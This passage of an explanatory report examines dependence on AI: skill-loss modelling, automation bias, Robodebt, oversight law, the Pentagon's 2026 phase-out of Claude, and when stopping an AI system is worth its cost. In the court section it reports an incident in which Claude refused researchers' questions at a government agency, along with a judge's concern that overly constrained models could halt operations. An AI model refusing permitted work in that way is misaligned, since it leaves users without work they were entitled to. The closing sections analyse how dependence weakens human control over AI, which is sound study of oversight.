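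Park and colleagues then simulated people doing a fixed share of tasks without AI, with *K* at 0.9. Doing 20% of tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. They correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but the simulated people started at about 0.8, so they still lost most of their skill. Keeping skill just above half required doing 40% of tasks without AI.

One objection to worrying about skill loss is that people have always given up old skills and learned new ones. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a second skill. When people put the time they had saved into the second skill, their total capability rose slightly, but only while the AI was poor at that skill. Once the AI was good at both skills, people's ability in both collapsed. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing mental arithmetic to calculators did little harm, because calculators are reliable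 and arithmetic is a narrow skill. But language models can take over reasoning, writing and judgement, and they still make mistakes that people need those same abilities to catch.

### Problems with the model

The threshold of 0.85 comes from the simulation. In the equations alone, people who start near full skill and delegate almost nothing stay skilled for any *K* below 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to random fluctuations, which push some people over the dividing line. The simulated people also start with less skill and delegate a tenth of their work, so the exact threshold probably depends on those assumptions too.

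The evidence behind the forgetting rates is thin. Park and colleagues take one figure each from studies of students, doctors, drivers who use satellite navigation, and pilots, and for each group choose the rate that reproduces the figure. Because they adjust one rate to match one number, they could fit any decline this way. The calculation also leaves out the learning half of the first equation, so it does not test the feedback that produces the threshold. For pilots, they use a 38% failure rate on basic awareness tasks, but cite a different paper by Casner and Schooler, on what pilots think about while the automation flies.

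Park and colleagues also fit the first equation to the mathematics scores of 15 countries in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation. The equation fits well with only three adjustable numbers. The average score fell by 11 points between 2003 and 2018 and by another 17 by 2022, but the second period includes the pandemic school closures, and curricula and populations changed as well. Park and colleagues accept that the scores cannot establish a cause, and they call the threshold a hypothesis.

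They estimate *K* by dividing an AI model's scores on four tests, including medical and legal exams, by those of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, just past the threshold, or 0.83 if its disputed bar exam result is lowered. Every later model in their comparison scores at least 0.94. According to the simulation, values this high mean that professional skills should already be heading for collapse, but the studies of doctors show nothing that severe.

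A defender of the model can reply that it predicts where skills end up in the long run. People have to delegate work before they can forget how to do it, and most firms still use AI narrowly. Park and colleagues also warn that test scores may overstate what an AI system can do at work. This reply is reasonable for skills that fade slowly, such as those of pilots, which would take 29 years to halve at the fitted rate of 0.2% a month.

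It is less convincing for colonoscopy, where the fitted rate of skill loss is 2% a week. At that rate, which already allows for the examinations doctors still did without AI, they would have about 4% of their unassisted skill left after three years. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no decline.

In Park and colleagues' equation, relearning is about four times slower than forgetting. At their baseline rates, people who delegated fully would lose half their skill in about 23 time steps, while people without AI would need about 92 steps to go from no skill to half of full skill. That is a serious problem, but recovery would still be much faster than Park and colleagues claim when they say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover.

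The effect described by the second equation contributes more to keeping people dependent. As long as the AI is better than they are, they have no reason to practise, even though they could relearn the skill if they did. When *K* is above 1, as it would be for a superintelligence, the skilled state is no longer stable and everyone who delegates at all ends up dependent. But this assumes that people's only reason to practise is to outperform the AI. Chess programs have been better than every human for years, but people still study chess because they enjoy it and compete against each other. An employer would need some other reason to pay for practice, such as fear of an outage or a rule that requires it.

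The model's prediction that people lose skills as AI improves is easier to defend than its numbers, because practice preserves skill and people delegate more to better tools. It is still unknown whether skills would collapse suddenly, decline slowly, or fall modestly and then level off.

### From people to organisations

A firm can lose a skill without any of its employees forgetting anything. Suppose the insurance office automates its claims and stops hiring, and a tenth of its 50 handlers leave each year. There would be 17 left after ten years and two after thirty. If each experienced handler can train one newcomer a year, 17 handlers can rebuild a staff of 50 within two years, but two would need five. With none left, the office would have to start from whatever its former staff had written down.

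The number *ε* in the Park model has a similar role. Park and colleagues interpret it partly as the training programmes, documents and apprenticeships that let an institution relearn a skill. When they raised it from 0.01 to 0.25, recovery time fell from 78 time steps to 28.

Automation can also remove the work that helps beginners become experts. New handlers used to learn on simple claims, such as cracked windscreens, which the office would hand over first. A new handler who starts with disputed injury claims faces the hardest work before she has learned the basics. Junior programmers may face a similar problem. They learn partly from human reviewers' comments, which became much rarer at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

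AI may also help to train people, as Orzeszko and colleagues found in their small study of colonoscopy. But a firm must still hire beginners and give them work to do themselves. It has little commercial reason to do this if it expects never to need them, and a rival can save money by hiring experts trained elsewhere.

Written records preserve only part of what experienced staff know. A manual from when an insurer automated its claims may explain how to check a policy, but its prices and rules will be out of date, and nobody who uses the AI system every day has a reason to correct them. It may also leave out what claims handlers knew from experience, such as which repair firms tend to overcharge. The AI system's records may show what it paid on each claim without giving reasons a person could apply to the next one.

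Managers can easily miss this loss of skills, because they normally see only how well people and software perform together. Sánchez recommends measuring doctors' performance both with AI and without it. The Polish centres had figures for unassisted work only because they kept switching the software off.

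## How public administration comes to rely on automated decisions

Public bodies, much like firms, automate decisions because they have more cases than their staff can handle. But someone who disagrees with a benefits office can't switch to another one, as they could with an insurer. They can only ask the office to explain its decision and then to reverse it. As the office automates more of its work, fewer of its staff can explain or reverse its decisions.

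### From sorting files to deciding alone

Suppose a benefits office receives 400 applications a day for help with rent. At first it uses software only to sort them, so that simple applications go to junior staff and suspicious ones to investigators. An official still reads each file and makes the decision. She can explain it, and she or a colleague can reverse it, although they may not know why the software sent a particular applicant to the investigators.

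The office then lets the software recommend an outcome. An official still signs every decision, but she can explain it in her own words only if she has worked through the file herself. Formally, she can reject any recommendation. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a Dutch benefits tool whose entry in a public register describes it as support for caseworkers, who make the final decision. A member of a civil society organisation told the researchers that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers made those decisions. Caseworkers might be short of time, and they might have to justify any departure from Avola's output in writing and have quality-assurance staff check the justification.

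Next, the office lets each recommendation take effect unless an official objects within two days. Staff review only the few files that the software marks as doubtful. An official can still reverse a decision, but usually does so only if the applicant notices the mistake and complains.

Finally, the software decides alone. The only people who can explain a decision are those who maintain the software, and they may work for a supplier. Reversing a decision requires an appeal body whose staff can work out the right answer themselves. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) claims that reviewers of some Australian assessments can no longer reverse a decision themselves and can only order the system to assess the person again. A government that relies on software in this way also needs less cooperation from its officials, which affects political power as well as the accuracy of decisions.

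*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms for human oversight of automated decisions. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets the goals and reviews overall results. Approving each decision gives the most control, but when there are too many cases, people end up approving them without checking them properly.

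### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to it among 125 caseworkers employed by nonprofits in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food stamps, so they advise on the rules but do not decide claims.

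Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about who qualifies and what income counts. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. Gosciak and colleagues had written the suggestions in advance, which let them set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100%.

Chatbot suggestions helped caseworkers overall. The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly, while caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots (96% to 100% accurate) averaged 76% and those with the least accurate (53% to 73%) averaged 57%. But on the easy questions, which caseworkers usually got right by themselves, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds. Many of them followed the chatbot even though they knew enough to catch the mistake.

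Caseworkers also ignored good advice, as the doctors who used GPT-4 did. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%, compared with 22% for those without help.

Studies differ on how often judges follow automated advice. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes an experiment in which some judges saw a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, along with a recommendation. They followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. In other studies covered by the review, judges often overruled such advice.

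How well people check automated decisions seems to depend on who they are and how much effort checking takes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs, and several of the studies that found bias used online workers with no stake in the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An experienced official may therefore check decisions well when given enough time but poorly when rushed.

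### Robodebt

An Australian scheme popularly called Robodebt sent automated debt notices to people who had received social security benefits. It began with pilots in 2015 and ended in November 2019. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023. The commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains how the scheme worked.

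The Department of Human Services had long compared the income people declared with the income employers reported to the tax office. Where the two differed most, an official examined the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way.

Robodebt replaced most of that work with the following steps:

1. The system compared the two income figures and sent the person a letter asking her to explain any difference online.
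2. If she did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that income evenly across the fortnights of the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
3. If the average for a fortnight was higher than her benefit allowed, the system treated the difference as undeclared income and raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty.

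The law, however, based each payment on what a person had actually earned in that fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job. For the other half, she claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight. She correctly reports that she now earns nothing. The system takes her income for the year, A$26,000, and spreads it over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each. It then calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work. She receives a demand for A$5,850, plus a penalty of A$585, although she owes nothing.

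Income averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings are steady throughout the period. Professor Peter Whiteford analysed the department's data for the inquiry and found that almost no recipient with income had completely stable earnings, according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

The government planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years alone, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. Its pilots had shown that only about 40% of people would make contact, so it had good reason to expect the system would average most people's income by default. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online process. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes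 the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts and notifying people of them.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. People affected also received about A$112 million from a class action in 2022, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

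Robodebt was a simple automated system, not advanced AI. Its central calculation was a division that could be done on paper. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, technology lawyer Raymond Sun makes the same point.

### Why Robodebt ran for years

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme started. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way the government assessed income would not change.

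By January 2017, newspapers were carrying many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry but concluded that the system applied the law accurately. Ministers then cited his report when people questioned the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

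Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Several members of the appeals tribunal ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. In 2018, a law firm wrote in draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalised. When a recipient took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. It gave up averaging only after the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

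A public body may be unwilling to stop using an automated system even when stopping would cause little disruption. Robodebt, for example, would have been easy to switch off. Nobody's benefit payments relied on it, and the department could have gone back to reviewing 20,000 files a year. It kept running because the government had promised savings, and ministers and officials had already given assurances.

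The simplicity of the rule also made the mistake easy to find. Welfare groups could show what was wrong within months of the full launch, though the scheme continued for almost three more years. A modern AI model does not follow a short rule that outsiders can check against a payslip. If a much more capable system made an equally basic mistake, finding it would probably take longer, and critics might struggle to prove it.

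### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. For a small error, such as a missing document, it often demanded that parents repay everything they had received. Many fell into serious debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

From 2013, the authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications its officials should examine. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and it gave officials no reasons for the scores. It learned from past cases, so it was more sophisticated than Robodebt but still a simple scoring tool, not advanced AI.

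This model only sorted files, and officials made the decisions that ruined families. The harm came from both a harsh policy of full repayment, which the courts upheld for years, and software that disproportionately selected foreigners' files. Leaving the final decision to officials did not protect the parents, because the officials applied the same policy and had no way to question the selection.

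### The case for automated decisions

Human decisions about benefits are often slow and wrong. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 44% of food stamp denials in the United States are incorrect, and that the federal workers' compensation system has an error rate of 20% to 40%. When unemployment claims surged during the pandemic, the share of payments made on time fell from 90% to 52%. The outcome of a claim can depend more on which official handles it than on the facts. Good software could apply the same rule to everyone, at any hour, without a backlog.

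Some results support these hopes. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, which found that judges who used software to score the risk of reoffending gave low-risk offenders markedly less jail time, though racial disparities persisted. The Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles improved their accuracy by 40% on average, though they tended to use it less over time.

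Magesh and colleagues ran a randomised trial with the officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. Their AI system suggested which points in a claim needed following up and drafted questions for the worker and the employer. The officials rated it highly, and their results with it were much better than those in the department's past records. But officials in the same trial who worked without AI did just as well and just as fast, though the system may have made officials' work more alike. If the department had compared the results only with old records, it would have credited the software with an improvement that had some other cause, perhaps that people take more care during a trial.

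Applying a rule consistently is an advantage only if the rule is right. If each official makes different mistakes, a wrong decision affects one person and a colleague may notice it, but an automated mistake affects everyone in the same position. In 2013, Michigan introduced a system to detect fraudulent unemployment claims, and it falsely accused more than 20,000 people.

### What governments planned and used in 2025 and 2026

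The government of the United Arab Emirates aims to move half of its sectors, services and operations to autonomous AI agents within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the agents' role as "autonomous execution and decision-making". In May 2026, the Cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, the Dubai Media Office reported.

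These official pages describe targets and preparations but don't say how many decisions agents already make. Al Hammadi, in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations*, reports that officials were still working on the technology and data the plan would need. The UAE also announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help draft and revise its laws, and forecast that this would make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

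Albania's AI "minister" is a minister mostly in name. In September 2025, the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's website, would become minister for public procurement and keep corruption out of contract awards. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella.

The uses that agencies have begun are more modest. Magesh and colleagues report that the US Social Security Administration uses AI to flag possible errors in disability decisions and to group similar claims for review. The US patent office is using AI prototypes to speed up searches for earlier inventions. Officials still make the decisions in both cases.

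### Human oversight in law and in practice

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk when public authorities use them to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits (*AllotNet*, 2026). Article 14 of the Act requires that people can oversee such systems effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, overrule its output and stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions.

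The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The EU's data protection law is broader and protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing", as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* notes. Australia had no equivalent, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider one. Under such a law, departments that automated decisions would have to offer a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language and make their rules available to independent experts. The commission also recommended considering a body to audit such systems.

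A common objection to oversight rules is that an official who has only seconds for each file can't oversee the decisions. Suppose a benefits office uses software to assess 400 applications a day, and one official must approve them all. In a seven-hour day, she has 63 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, she can check only 28 applications, or 7% of them. Checking them all would take 15 officials, and the office probably bought the software to avoid employing that many.

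An official's cursory sign-off on an automated decision may be worse than none if it reassures people. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to judge legal decisions made by a person, by an algorithm, or by a person who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. Participants thought the algorithm less fair than the person, but adding a human reviewer removed the difference even when the reviewer did very little. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Ben Green, who found that governments have repeatedly used oversight requirements to justify systems without fixing their underlying problems.

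The objection applies more to badly staffed oversight than to oversight itself. The same paper reports a field experiment on college admissions in which reviewers saw one of two computer scores. Which score they saw did not systematically sway their decisions, though this does not prove that they would have caught a faulty one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several ways to get officials to evaluate a recommendation rather than simply approve it. An office can have officials record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, require reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, limit workloads, and audit a sample of the approvals. These measures all take staff time, and they work only while the office still employs people who can decide a case without the software.

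## Why an AI system in wide use is hard to remove

Robodebt would have been easy to switch off because nobody needed it for their daily work. An AI system that people throughout an organisation use every day is much harder to remove, even when the organisation has full authority to remove it. The best-documented case is that of the US Defense Department, which ordered its staff in February 2026 to phase out Claude and announced in October that they had stopped using it.

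### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

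That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding to.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible, which existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon held that it should decide how to use its tools within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said the country could not leave the military's rules to one private company, according to Toh and Mullins' *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026).

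On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

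### From the order to the last reported use

News reports date the ban differently because Hegseth announced the designation several days before he formally made it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, gives the March dates. A BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline gives the original deadline and the October statement.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
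|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. |
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attacked Iran. |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. |
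| 27 August | Hegseth's six months ended. |
| 10 September | Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models. |
| 5 October | The Pentagon said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. |

The removal took 220 days, 39 more than Hegseth had allowed. During the phase-out, the Pentagon barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor but required Anthropic itself to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The administration has renamed the department.)

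Much of the difficulty came from the systems that contained Claude. The most important was the Maven Smart System, run by the software company Palantir. Military analysts use Maven to organise satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. Maven passed data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, and officials often used it to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

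In March, Military Times carried a Reuters report based on interviews with Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors. Reuters reported that developers had built many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software as well as replace the model. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, some staff who had used Claude to search large datasets were doing the work by hand in Microsoft Excel, which was slower.

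Accounts of the final weeks conflict. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Several people told the BBC, however, that the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September for intelligence work and operations against Iran. Some of this use may have been in the tenth of the work that had not yet moved, but the BBC's sources also described Claude as embedded in Maven.

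The Pentagon may still have been using Claude for some purposes after October. On 20 November, an interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using it at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities," and ruled out supply chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses to allow, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer did not rule out other uses. In May, he had described Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software, as a separate matter for the whole government.

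Technical difficulty only partly explains the 220 days. The war began the day after the order, so a sudden stop would have been unusually dangerous. Staff also had reason to think the courts or a settlement might reverse the order.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She found that Anthropic could not access Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, so the company could not switch it off or enforce its own restrictions. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. Lin also rejected a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, but she agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

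The federal appeals court in Washington considered the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and in April refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges wrote that they were weighing a financial risk to one company against the military's access to "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". On 25 September, they upheld the designation two to one.

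The courts disagreed partly because the laws differ. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that Lin read the first law as requiring a hostile motive and found none. The majority in Washington held that the second law required only a reasonable concern about risk. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice.

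The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, probably the episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin also discussed. Lin gave it little weight because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, warned that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. His concern was about dependence as well as trust, since a refusal in the middle of an operation does much more damage if commanders have nothing else to use.

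Both rulings still stood in late November. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its own systems and contract work, while Lin's ruling against the broader measures remains in place. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had decided first and found reasons later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings.

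### The parts of the switching cost

Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has published a total for what the move cost, but the interviews show where the money and time went.

Rebuilding workflows was probably the largest technical job. A workflow is a series of automated steps, and developers adjust its instructions until a particular model reliably gives the right output. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions, so developers have to test each step and often rewrite it. Pentagon developers also complained that they would lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

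Then someone has to certify the new system for military use. One contractor told Reuters this could take months, and Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, said it could take 12 to 18 months when the new system replaces an existing one. The Pentagon finished the whole move in just over seven months, so either it sped up the process or his estimate did not apply to most of these systems. Certification can also add to the other burdens of switching, because an office that has rebuilt its software must keep using the old system, or work by hand, until the new one is approved.

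The Pentagon also had to retrain people. A contractor said its technical staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". In July, a Pentagon task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Some of this knowledge, such as how to break a task into steps, carries over from one model to another. Knowledge of where a particular model tends to make mistakes carries over less well, so staff may trust a new model too much or too little until they learn its weaknesses.

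If the substitute is worse, users remain worse off after the switch. Opinions differed on whether Claude's substitutes were worse. In March, one contractor called Claude the best model and said that Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. Neither was neutral, since the contractor had worked with Claude and Michael was defending the decision to remove it. The models may also have improved between March and September.

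Restrictions on government computers can matter more than the choice of model. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed GenAI.mil, which did not allow users to build agents or connect the AI to their email.

Finally, some staff resisted the change. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were delaying the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement.

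Waiting can be sensible for a single office. Suppose that moving to another model costs $10 million and managers see a 40% chance of a settlement before the deadline. Waiting saves $4 million on average, so it is worthwhile unless the delay itself would cost more. Managers had some reason to hope for a settlement, since Trump met Amodei twice at the White House in the week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude. But when many offices make the same calculation, the whole organisation misses its deadline.

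### If there had been no rival model

The Pentagon could remove Claude because other companies sold similar models. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers, and during the dispute the Pentagon signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

However, a rival product is a ready substitute only once staff can use it. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. Certifying a second model and testing it in Maven beforehand would probably have avoided much of the delay. But the Pentagon would have had to pay for a system it seldom used, just as the insurance office would have to pay for claims handlers it did not normally need.

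With no rival model, the Pentagon would have had to return to spreadsheets and human analysts until another model was developed, and the same analysts would have had more work during a war. Hegseth's threat to leave Anthropic would also have been much weaker. He might have relied instead on his other threat, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. A government that cannot replace a system has strong reasons either to accept the supplier's conditions or to take control of it.

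Twice in eight years, the Pentagon replaced one company with another and kept the AI-assisted work going, without becoming less dependent on AI. Google was the main industry partner on Project Maven, the programme that produced the Maven platform, until its employees protested in 2018. Palantir then took over the contract. Toh and Mullins, who want the government to rebuild its own technical expertise, point out that Palantir owns the platform although taxpayers paid to develop it.

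A superintelligence might have no close rival, which would make it harder to replace. If one company's system were far ahead of the others, a government could still switch to a competitor, but it would lose the capabilities that only the best system had. This is an extrapolation, and it would be wrong if several developers remained close to each other. In 2026, the leading models were similar enough that Pentagon staff disagreed about which was best.

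### When stopping is worth the cost

Switching is usually the cheaper option, but it does not help if the danger comes from AI systems of every make. A government would then have to decide whether to stop using them altogether. A simple rule is to stop when the expected harm from continuing is greater than the cost of stopping. If *p* is the probability of serious harm, *H* is the size of that harm and *C* is the interruption cost, the government should stop the system when

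*p* × *H* > *C*.

Dividing both sides by *H* shows that the probability must exceed *C*/*H*. Suppose the harm would be $3 trillion and stopping the system would cost $30 billion. Stopping it is then justified if the probability of harm is above 1%. If the economy comes to depend on the system and the cost rises to $300 billion, the threshold rises to 10%. A government that put the probability at 5% would stop the system in the first case and keep it running in the second, although the system would be equally dangerous in both.

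In the insurance example, the interruption cost grew with the square of the time needed to restore service, so the cost rises tenfold if recovery takes only about 3.2 times as long, such as 32 days instead of 10.

The rule assumes that stopping the system prevents all of the harm. If stopping it would prevent only half, perhaps because other countries would keep running similar systems, the thresholds double to 2% and 20%. The rule also assumes that whoever decides counts all of the harm. A minister might count only a tenth of it, because the rest would fall on other countries or come after she had left office. She would then stop the system only if the probability was above 10% in the cheaper case, and would not stop it in the more expensive case even if disaster were certain.

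Shutting down an AI system because of a small risk of disaster is hard to defend afterwards. If governments shut down 100 systems that each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, about 99 of the shutdowns would have been unnecessary. The public would see the losses from every shutdown but would rarely know whether it had prevented a disaster.

No one can reliably tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 10% chance. An organisation can measure the cost of an interruption much more easily, and can reduce it in advance. The rule is also a poor guide to the risk of human extinction, because it treats a loss that nobody could recover from as an ordinary sum of money. Many people would want to stop at a far lower probability than the rule gives.

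The Pentagon's phase-out shows why it also matters how a system is removed. The department called Claude a security risk but kept using it for seven months of 2026. Lin concluded that the department did not really fear sabotage, since it had also kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic. But an organisation that takes a risk seriously may still phase a system out slowly if stopping suddenly during a war would be more dangerous than using it for a few more months.

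### How dependence weakens the power to restrain AI

Dependence can also make it harder for governments to stop companies from developing more dangerous systems. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. For example, governments could lose track of the chips used to train AI, or developers could find ways to train powerful models with fewer chips or release a dangerous model that people can copy. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

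Societal dependence on AI makes restraint politically difficult. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, voters and officials notice the immediate harms of restricting it more than the dangers of continuing. Investors who paid for data centres expecting better models would also lose money if AI were restricted. People might oppose restrictions because they value AI companions or hope for medical discoveries, though Barnett notes that job losses and misuse could instead lead the public to support them.

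He rates dependence as difficult to reverse, and five of the other problems, including the release of a dangerous model, as almost impossible to reverse. These ratings are his own judgements. He also argues that dependence and the political influence of AI companies worsen each other's effects. A company has more influence when the public relies on its products, and it can use that influence to oppose restrictions.

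Barnett's proposal would limit new training but let people keep using existing systems, which would avoid much of the disruption. That works only if the existing systems are safe enough to keep. If a dangerous model were already in use, governments would have to monitor or restrict its use, which he considers much harder.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a related problem, in which dependence on a system weakens people's control over it but leaves their formal authority intact. They argue that the useful test is whether people could reverse the delegation in practice. The insurance office reached this point in its last stage, when it could still switch the software off but could not survive doing so.

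They also distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. Switching off one model may leave other copies running, and it does not undo actions that people or other software have already taken on the model's advice. The Pentagon's removal of Claude, for example, did not by itself remove the software Claude had helped write.

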